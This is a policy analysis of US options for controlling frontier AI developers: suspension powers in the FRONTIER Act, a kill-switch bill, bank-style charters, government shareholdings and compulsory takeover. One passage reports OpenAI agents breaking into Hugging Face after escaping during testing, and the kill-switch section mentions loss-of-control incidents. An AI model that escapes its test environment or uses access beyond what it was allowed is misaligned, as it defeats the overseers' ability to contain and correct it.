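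Under the June draft, a verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately safe. The July text, the FRONTIER Act, makes an exception for a verifier that found the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer ignored. Without this exception, a verifier that discovered a serious problem late would have a reason to keep quiet about it.

One clause of the bill resembles a licence because it bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a yearly disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the bill gives officials no power to refuse a properly completed statement, so the clause only requires registration. The fine for not filing is $10,000 a day, about what Anthropic earned every seven seconds in the first nine months of 2026.

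### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act's main addition to the June draft would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover development, internal use and release, and would work in stages.

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The secretary can skip this if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing.

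2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The secretary has to disclose the evidence and bears the burden of proof. However, the secretary or an officer of the secretary's choosing also conducts the hearing.

3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model offline, the secretary needs a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, each time on new findings.

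4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. That is about two hours of Anthropic's average revenue, so the possible ten-year prison sentence for wilful violations would probably deter executives more.

A developer would know much more than Anthropic did in June, because each order must state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions. But no court may review the evidence for a provisional order until a final order exists. The secretary could therefore impose a suspension that lasted as long as Fable's, then withdraw it without a judge considering whether it was justified. The bill makes an exception for claims that the power itself is unconstitutional. It is unclear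 whether this would cover a company that accused the secretary of retaliating against its speech, as Anthropic successfully accused the Pentagon in California.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June order, but it might not have prevented that order, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter cited the risk of foreign military intelligence obtaining the models. Officials who can give a reason other than catastrophic risk could still use the older, vaguer powers. The Pentagon could also still exclude suppliers, since that power concerns what the government buys.

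### Shutdown orders and charters

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). It would be fairly easy to check that a company has such a switch. The homeland security secretary could order its use after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

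The shutdown power has a lower threshold than the FRONTIER Act's, but one that depends more on facts. It would apply after an incident such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. This trigger leaves less room for abuse because an official can invent an imminent risk more easily than ten deaths, but the harm may already have happened by the time the power applies.

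The two bills could conflict if Congress passed both without reconciling them. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law would authorise a suspension on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly refers to the Act's procedure. A developer facing a shutdown order from Homeland Security could therefore argue that the order was unenforceable.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the only one of the four proposals that would license developers. It is a framework rather than an introduced bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter, while a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to be shown to be safe in isolated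 government facilities and receive federal approval before release.

The conditions go well beyond safety. Boards would include a union representative and a public-interest advocate. A company could own AI systems or AI infrastructure but not both, which would presumably force Google to separate its models from its cloud business. The framework does not yet define an "AI company", so it is unclear how many firms it would affect.

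Jayapal's model is the oversight of national banks, but an agency now charters those banks, not Congress. When Congress did charter banks, renewal was uncertain. The First Bank of the United States lost its charter in 1811 after the vice president broke a Senate tie by voting against renewal, and President Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832. An AI developer would need the consent of the House, the Senate and probably the president. Each could demand something in return, like the skipper in Hart and Moore's example, and Congress could end a company's right to operate by not voting on renewal. Some of Anthropic's purchase commitments run to 2045, so the company would face at least one renewal while still paying for them.

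### Prospects after the November elections

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Progress in committee had been slow. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (August 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session to amend the bill and add language on containing AI systems. In September, Obernolte was still hoping for a first hearing in November.

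Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal rules, and would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Developers would thus get less relief from state law and face more duties than under the July text.

President Trump may veto any of these bills. In September he wrote that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The audit and kill switch proposals have Republican sponsors and might attract some of those votes, but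 Jayapal's charters seem far less likely to.

Lieu plans to keep pressing for his bill. Crowell & Moring also describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency. The agency's powers would matter more than the pause, because developers could not resume until the agency existed.

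### What developers have asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities and be able to revoke licences. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His early support is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have accepted, because in 2023 no bill existed and the burden of a licence was hypothetical.

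OpenAI proposed the most explicit trade in its March 2025 submission to a White House consultation, offering voluntary cooperation with the federal government in exchange for relief from state AI bills. Google asked in the same consultation for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and Meta later funded political groups that oppose strict state AI laws. OpenAI has since gone further than its 2025 offer by proposing binding federal legislation.

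Anthropic opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025 and called for a federal transparency standard. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory third-party testing, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). After the order against Fable, the company also supported a statutory power to block releases.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI have been less specific about federal powers. Like Altman, they agreed in September with Amodei's call for slower development, but that does not commit their companies to any bill. WLRN does not list Meta's Mark Zuckerberg among those who agreed.

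Saxena reported in September that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said disclosure and third-party audits already had support from both the large developers and safety advocates. He did not mention suspension powers. This fits the prediction that developers accept narrow, checkable duties before open-ended discretion, although Liccardo wants a bill to pass, so he has reason to emphasise agreement. Developers may also support audits because state laws already require some of the same disclosures. Narrow duties did not satisfy everyone, however. ArentFox Schiff noted in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that some in the industry opposed the June draft even though it offered relief from state law and contained no suspension power.

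Export law already gave the government power to block Anthropic's releases, with no published test and little prospect of a quick appeal. A statute with criteria and deadlines would reduce the government's discretion over a developer in that position, so Anthropic's support for a power to block releases contradicts the prediction less than it seems to.

### The White House Accord

President Trump signed the accord of 29 September alongside Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It resembles the FRONTIER Act's audit rules but lacks the Act's fines, its licensed verifiers and the commerce secretary's power to suspend.

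The administration had reason to answer public alarm with a voluntary accord instead of legislation. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies since the June draft, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and two weeks before the signing Trump had dismissed the industry's own calls for regulation.

The evidence that the companies accepted the accord as a substitute is much weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI had both publicly asked for federal rules, and the reported terms gave signatories neither relief from state law nor protection from another order like the one in June. A simpler explanation is that signing had few drawbacks, while refusing might have offended an administration that had recently blacklisted one developer and taken its models offline. The accord does not bind the Democrats who will run the next Congress, but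 it could still weaken the case for a statute, because opponents can cite it as proof that the industry is already under control.

### Would a licence do more good than harm?

The main argument for licensing is that it can prevent harm that no later penalty would repair. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the threat of a lawsuit deters too little when the damage could exceed what the company owns. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the damage could easily exceed the assets of even a company with over $100 billion in cash. Licensing also requires developers to produce evidence of safety, whereas a suspension power leaves officials to discover the danger themselves. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators,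 which must all meet public terms before they do business.

Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because they escaped during testing. To prevent such an incident, a government would also have to supervise development, and officials would have to judge unfinished systems whose abilities even the developer does not yet know.

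Another objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics made the same argument about Altman's proposal in 2023. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this objection by reserving its most expensive duties for companies that have already spent $10 billion. Jayapal's framework would require small companies to get charters too, so it would be more likely to protect incumbents.

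Verifiers could also be captured. They would depend on fees from perhaps half a dozen very large developers, each of which chooses its own verifier and might prefer a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill requires conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly federal report on the verifiers' independence. The threat of losing their licences would probably do more to keep verifiers independent, if the Under Secretary is willing to use it against one the whole industry likes.

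The opposite danger is political abuse, in which a regulator is too hostile to a particular company. Both can occur together if one developer persuades officials to act against another. The government acted against Fable on information from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a rival's employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident. Whistleblowers need that confidentiality, so the better safeguard is the bill's requirement that the secretary disclose the evidence at the hearing.

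Deadlines and appeal rights can reduce hold-up considerably. Suppose a model earns $12 million a day, a tenth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in 2026, and an official threatens an unjustified ban. The ban would cost the developer $4.4 billion if a court took a year to lift it, but $540 million if it lapsed after 45 days. A developer that saw a one-in-five chance of the official going ahead would make concessions worth up to $876 million to avoid the longer ban, but only $108 million to avoid the shorter one. The difference shrinks if the secretary follows the 45-day ban with a final order that courts are slow to review.

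Fixed criteria would help too, but the FRONTIER Act does not guarantee them. If the secretary has published methods for judging risk, a final order must include an assessment that applies them. The bill does not require the secretary to publish any, and a secretary who wants to keep their discretion has a reason not to.

Fixed criteria can also go out of date. The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

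## Government shareholdings and golden shares

A licence lets a government stop a company without owning any of it. Shares can give a government cash-flow rights, control rights, or both. Cash-flow rights are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds of a sale. Control rights give power over decisions and include votes, board seats and vetoes. An ordinary share carries both, but a company can also issue shares that carry only one.

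A state that only wants money hardly needs shares, because it can tax profits or charge for a permit. The United States already charges Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, for permits. Under a January 2026 export rule, approval for certain chip sales to China requires the seller to hand over part of the proceeds, an estimated 15 to 20 per cent according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). Shares have an advantage over a tax on profits when a developer spends nearly all its revenue on research, because it may pay little of that tax for years while its shares already reflect the profits investors expect later.

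| Arrangement | Claim on profits | Say in decisions | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | About 10%, and possibly 5% more | Almost none | In force since August 2025 |
| US Steel | None | Vetoes over named decisions, one director | In force since June 2025 |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Half the votes, and matching board seats | Not passed; lapses in January |
| OpenAI's suggestion | 5% | Not public | Talks, with no announced deal |

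### Intel

In August 2025 President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker. Trump said he had suggested the stake to Tan, who agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The government paid the $8.9 billion with money it had already awarded Intel for other purposes. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026), $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme for secure chip production. Intel had been building factories in the expectation of public support, so asking for shares in return for the same support was close to a textbook hold-up.

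Intel's announcement and its filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2025 set out the terms:

1. The government buys 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a stake of 9.9 per cent.
2. It gets no board seat and no special rights to information.
3. It must vote as Intel's board recommends, with limited exceptions.
4. It receives a five-year warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers a further 5 per cent at $20 a share, and the government can use it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which runs the factories.

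The voting clause strengthens Intel's directors, since nearly a tenth of the votes will normally support them against dissatisfied shareholders. Only the warrant affects a strategic decision, whether to sell control of the factories, and it discourages a sale more as the share price rises. The government's holding was worth roughly $41 billion in late October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, or about $95 a share. At that price, a sale would let the government buy some 240 million shares for about $18 billion less than they were worth. When the deal was signed, with the shares near $25, the discount would have been little more than $1 billion. The higher share price has turned the warrant from a mild deterrent into a serious obstacle to a sale, even though its terms have not changed.

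### US Steel

British governments introduced golden shares in the 1980s to keep a veto over companies they were privatising. The American government obtained one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel. The government did not have to pay for its share because it could block the takeover on national security grounds, as President Biden had already done once. Nippon could have kept fighting in court, but it would have risked losing the purchase.

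The share gives the government no claim on profits. According to the two companies' joint announcement of 18 June 2025, it lets the government appoint one independent director and requires the consent of the president or his designee before US Steel can:

1. reduce the investments it has promised, which come to about $11 billion by 2028;
2. change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
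3. re-register the company outside the United States;
4. transfer production or jobs abroad;
5. acquire certain competing businesses in the United States;
6. take certain decisions on closing or idling plants, on trade, on labour and on buying materials abroad.

The company's amended charter gives the right of consent to Trump or his designee while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce Departments afterwards. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Steel had planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the company that the president would use the golden share to prevent this, and US Steel dropped the plan.

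A similar share in a frontier developer would need different wording. A veto over moving the headquarters would achieve little at Anthropic, whose official headquarters is a mail drop. A veto over moving production or jobs would affect the company much more, but someone would have to define those terms. For example, an official could call it a transfer of production if Anthropic served Canadian customers from a Canadian data centre. None of the public proposals for AI companies includes such a list of vetoes.

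### A tenth of the profits or one veto

Suppose a developer is worth $1,000 billion. The government can hold either 10 per cent of the company in non-voting shares or a single share that lets it veto relocation. If the developer moved abroad, the public would lose taxes, jobs and security. The table shows the value of the government's shares plus any payment it receives, minus the public's loss.

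| | 10% non-voting stake | Veto over relocation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving would make the company less valuable | It stays: +$100 billion | It stays: 0 |
| Moving would add $60 billion to its value and cost the public $40 billion | It leaves: 106 − 40 = +$66 billion | It pays about $50 billion for consent: 50 − 40 = +$10 billion |
| Moving would add $60 billion to its value and cost the public $150 billion | It leaves: 106 − 150 = −$44 billion | It stays: 0 |

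The payment in the second row is halfway between what the public loses and what the company gains. The company would be more likely to build a domestic factory or data centre than to pay cash, since paying for official consent looks like bribery. The example assumes that the government won't pay the company to stay, because other companies would then threaten to leave too.

The stake never affects where the company goes, but it is still the better choice for the government unless the company's departure would cost the public more than $106 billion, the value of the shares after the move. A government that fears losing a military advantage might well put the cost of a frontier AI developer's departure above that.

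The stake costs the owners $100 billion immediately. The veto weakens them in every later negotiation, even if they have no plans to move, because they can no longer threaten to leave. In the earlier investment example, a licensed developer invested less when it had no exit route. A one-off, non-voting stake in the whole company would leave investment unchanged in that example, because the government would bear a tenth of the costs and receive a tenth of the gains. This holds only if the owners believe that the government won't demand a larger stake later. Trump has said that he "should have asked for more" from Intel, according to a Reuters column.

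### The Sanders plan

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would transfer both money and control on a much larger scale. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from large AI models, data centres, computing hardware or advanced robotics. Each would pay a tax in newly issued shares until a public fund held half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the fund for free, halving the value of each existing share. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate their AI operations.

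The fund would receive half of every class of share, which matters because AI companies distribute votes unevenly. At Anthropic, the founders' voting share would leave a buyer of half the ordinary shares in the minority. The bill would apparently oblige Anthropic to issue a matching founders' share to the fund, whatever the company's charter says. With exactly half the votes, the fund could block a proposal but couldn't pass one if all the other shareholders opposed it. Other shareholders seldom all vote the same way, so the fund would usually prevail.

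A seven-member commission would cast these votes. The president would nominate its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would fill as many board seats as the shares allowed. Its representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's financial interests. Other shareholders could not challenge them for doing so. The commission would therefore share residual control, for example over whether to train a particular model.

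The tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, including shares for its staff. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already owned by the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors and issues the fund a matching number of shares. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the new investors hold $10 billion, the fund $55 billion and the earlier private owners $45 billion. The earlier owners have lost $5 billion to the fund, which is half the amount raised. At that rate, about $40 billion would have passed to the fund when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, and a company that expected such a transfer would borrow more or build less.

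Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to share in wealth that he says AI companies built from humanity's collective knowledge. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5 per cent of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. That estimate uses current valuations, which would probably fall if Congress seemed likely to pass the bill. The bill's summary, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, adds that companies could not escape the tax by moving offshore if they were still managed from the United States or kept mostly the same shareholders.

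Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take over in January, but Trump would probably veto the bill if it were reintroduced. The companies or their shareholders might also challenge the bill's constitutionality, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*.

### The talks with OpenAI

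Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the administration that AI companies could donate shares to start a public fund, according to the Miami Herald. OpenAI published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" in April 2026. In early June the news outlet NOTUS reported preliminary talks between senior officials and major AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares. Asked about this, Trump said it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". He also said he and Sanders were not far apart on economics.

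The fullest account of OpenAI's talks with the Trump administration is *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Altman and his colleagues suggested that each leading American developer give 5 per cent of its shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays residents a dividend. People familiar with the talks called them "conceptual" and said that a deal might require an act of Congress. In *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, Ziady (2026) valued OpenAI's 5 per cent at about $42.6 billion. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI could offer a 5% stake to the US government* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether the shares would carry votes or whether the government would hold them directly.

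OpenAI's competitors would pay for most of this plan. Hill and Menke estimate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5 per cent of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would be worth about $800 billion in total. OpenAI's 5 per cent would be around a twentieth of that at its July valuation. Google and Microsoft would also be giving away part of their search and software businesses, so they have good reason to hesitate. Anthropic had held no talks about government ownership by July, according to a source quoted by Reuters. The company has instead suggested a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on AI companies, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* reported. The public would receive money under that plan but would not own shares.

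Trump said "I might" when asked around the start of October whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced an agreement by late November.

### Why a developer might offer shares

One reason for public shareholdings is legitimacy. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that people who share in the gains may be more willing to trust AI companies with systems that affect schools, courts and jobs. One company acting alone is unlikely to pay out enough to have this effect. If a fund held only OpenAI's 5 per cent and paid out a twentieth of its value each year, each American would receive about $6. With all six companies, the payment would be nearly $120, which is still a small fraction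 of the $1,000 that Alaskans received in 2025 and too little to change the minds of most people who expect to lose their jobs to AI.

Shares might also protect a developer from harsher measures. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), the blogger Mike Masnick describes the idea as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. The Intel deal lends this some support, because Trump stopped criticising Intel once the government had its stake. But the price looks high if OpenAI mainly feared another order like the one against Claude Fable 5. Even if that order had stopped all of Anthropic's sales, the loss would have been about a twentieth of what OpenAI would give up. The offer makes more sense as insurance against the Sanders bill. Losing half the company would cost OpenAI's owners $426 billion, so giving up 5 per cent is worthwhile if it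 makes that outcome at least ten percentage points less likely.

But the government could still act against a developer after taking a stake in it, since it would keep both the shares and every power it had before. Kalash, who thinks a small stake could be cheaper than punitive regulation, also insists that it must not exempt the developer from safety, liability or competition law. If the government followed that advice, the developer's only protection would be the government's goodwill.

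Altman may also hope for government contracts, one of several explanations discussed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. This explanation fits the reported plan less well, because if every developer gave the government the same percentage, none would have an advantage as a supplier, except perhaps the one that proposed the plan. A private deal for OpenAI alone would be much stronger evidence that Altman was seeking favour.

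Issuing non-voting shares to the government would reduce the value of every investor's holding, but managers would stay in charge and benefit from better relations with Washington. Managers may therefore be more willing to give up shares than to accept a veto. Government ownership can also put off foreign customers. Intel warned of this in its 2025 filing, when it earned about three quarters of its revenue abroad. An AI developer whose foreign customers remember the June order would have at least as much reason to worry.

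### Owner, regulator and customer

A government that owned shares in a developer it regulates and buys from could lose money by making a strict decision. If delaying an OpenAI model reduced the company's value by a tenth, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The government would lose nothing by delaying the model of a competitor it held no shares in. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, compares this to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

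If the government held equal stakes in every developer, it would have no reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to be lenient with all of them. Axios observed in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that a stake would give the government a financial incentive to help these companies grow. A few billion dollars is little compared with the federal budget, so the money alone would probably not sway a president, but one who had publicly boasted about the government's investments might find it harder to take a decision that lowered their value. The government owned stakes in 41 companies by late November, by the Cato Institute's count, and Democrats in Congress have asked what prevents these holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

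The Sanders bill creates a different conflict, since the government would sit on the boards of rival companies. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that competition law normally bars the same person from being a director of two competitors. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behaviour, but its representatives would all pursue the same goals. The ban could also defeat one of Sanders's aims, which is to let the public slow AI down, because a commission that voted for a slowdown at both OpenAI and Anthropic would arguably be coordinating them.

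Kalash's remedy is a public fund separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent, with a narrow financial mandate. The state would still put contracts out to open tender and would not promise to rescue a failing company. Intel's terms already satisfy part of this, since the government has no board seat and must usually vote with the board. But the Commerce Department, which made that investment, also controls exports of Intel's chips.

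A separate fund would make it harder for officials to give companies instructions through their boards, and published voting records, which the Sanders bill requires, would make interference easier to spot. But the government would still benefit when shares in companies it regulates rose. Norway largely avoids this problem because its oil fund invests only abroad, in companies that the Norwegian state mostly doesn't regulate. A US fund set up to share the profits of American AI developers can't invest only abroad.

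Even with limited votes, the government would keep its other means of influence. Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive before the government owned any shares in the company. In November 2026, Nvidia's board, allegedly under intense lobbying from the White House, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him. The government had no stake in Nvidia.

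## Compulsory takeover of an AI developer

A government that wants complete control of a developer could take the company without its owners' consent, though no government has yet done this to a frontier developer. Even if American law allowed a takeover, the company might not be worth what the state paid for it, so whether a takeover is legal and what the state would hold afterwards are separate questions.

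### Why the president would need Congress

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the federal government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but the amendment does not specify who in the government may decide to do so. The leading authority on that question is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to stop most American steel production. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills, but for the government. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A district judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against the government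 by six votes to three.

Justice Black, writing for the Court, held that a power to seize property must come from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed certain seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions and called the procedure in one of them too cumbersome for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes. Black held that the president could not take factories as commander of the armed forces either, because taking them to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

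Later courts have mostly followed Justice Jackson's separate opinion. In his view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress has said or implied. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had ignored them.

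The ruling leaves more room for a seizure than its reputation suggests. According to *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, an Encyclopedia.com entry on the case, only Justices Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Justice Clark thought that where Congress had prescribed no procedure, the president's power depended on the gravity of the emergency. Justice Burton left open what a president could do about an imminent attack. Including the three dissenters, seven of the nine justices did not rule out a seizure in an extreme emergency that Congress had not provided for. A president might have a stronger emergency argument for seizing an AI developer if a model were out of control, or if a foreign army were about to steal it, than if the Pentagon simply wanted better terms.

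Congress can authorise a takeover. It set the compensation for the railways that President Wilson took over in the First World War, and in 1946 it gave the government a monopoly on the material for nuclear weapons. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which The Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. From January, a Democratic Congress would need President Trump's agreement to pass any such law, or enough votes to override his veto.

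### The seizure powers that remain

In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel a contract. Title II of the Act once also let the government requisition materials, property and facilities for national defence, but it ended in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals of the Act since 1950, and none has brought Title II back. A court could conclude that Congress considered this power and withdrew it, which would put a president who seized a developer in Jackson's weakest position. The government would reply that Congress let the power expire but never prohibited its use.

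Another seizure power, in the Selective Service Act of 1948, is still in force. As Justice Clark explained, it lets the president take immediate possession of a plant if its owner refuses or fails to fill a defence order on time. The clause was written for factories. A data centre may well count as a plant, but Anthropic rents most of its hardware, so the government would be seizing the property of Amazon, Google or a landlord. It is also doubtful that a model is the kind of article the armed forces can order under the clause. Possession of a plant would not give the government shares in the company or authority over its staff.

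A government could benefit from seizing a developer even if the seizure was unlawful. Truman's government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks and could return them roughly as it found them, but if officials copied a model's weights in that time, a court could not reliably undo it. Eight weeks is also a large part of the time a model leads its competitors. But the developer would ask for an injunction within hours, and might get one before the government had learned to use what it had taken. If the developer had publicly criticised the administration, it could also argue retaliation, as Anthropic successfully did in California.

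### What compensation would cost

Courts usually set just compensation at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay. The table gives orders of magnitude for several kinds of takeover.

| What the government takes | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.5 trillion | Offer price in November 2026 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | $2.4 trillion | The same, plus OpenAI's July valuation |
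| All six companies in OpenAI's proposed public fund | $16 trillion | 5 per cent of them is worth about $800 billion |
| Control of Anthropic for one year | $75 billion | An assumed return of 5 per cent on its market value |

The federal government spent about $7 trillion in 2025, so taking over Anthropic alone would cost more than a fifth of a year's spending. The government would get around $200 billion back in the company's cash, but it would also inherit the company's far larger purchase commitments. Temporary control looks far cheaper, but the owners could also claim for lasting damage. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a laundry's owners could claim for customers they lost while the army ran it.

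The government might first try to reduce the price it would have to pay for the developer. Courts generally disregard a fall in value caused by the planned taking, but they would find it much harder to separate out the effects of an earlier blacklisting or export ban. A rescue could be cheaper still. In 2008 the government acquired almost 80 per cent of the insurer AIG in exchange for an emergency loan. A trial court later found that the government had exceeded its powers but awarded the shareholders nothing, because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed the claim because the shareholder had no right to bring it.

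Compensation also weakens the threat of takeover for investors. In the worked example on investment, seizure did so much damage because the government paid nothing for the company. If investors expect the full market price, they lose little and have no strong reason to invest less. The threat then mainly affects people who care about running the company, such as Anthropic's founders, who hold most of the votes. Owners have more to fear from an unlawful seizure. In the steel case, the Supreme Court noted that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for property that officials had taken without authority.

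### How a seized developer could fall behind

jhallard asks what a government would have after it had forced a developer to submit. His scenario follows a single uncooperative company through six stages:

1. The government forces the company to provide an existing model on official terms. Within a year, the model may be no better than what skilled hobbyists can run at home.

2. The government demands the newest model and gets it. But the model refuses tasks that look like automated killing or domestic surveillance. The refusals are in the weights, so nobody can simply switch off a filter.

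3. After a legal fight, the company has to train a version without the refusals. Three or four essential researchers resign within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. Reorganising their teams slows down unrelated projects too.

4. Investors notice that the state can requisition the technology, and the company's value falls. Raising money becomes harder, and the company may no longer be able to afford the computing power it has committed to buy.

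5. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, reports and more classified work. Security clearances divide the workforce. Employees' shares are now worth less than they expected, so the people who came for the money start to leave as well.

6. Customers move to better products, and the company loses the usage data that helped it improve its models. The state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

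jhallard calls this a thought experiment and says that he invented the details. It also needs a lot to go wrong in sequence. If each of the five steps from one stage to the next had an 80 per cent chance of happening, the whole sequence would have a chance of only about 33 per cent.

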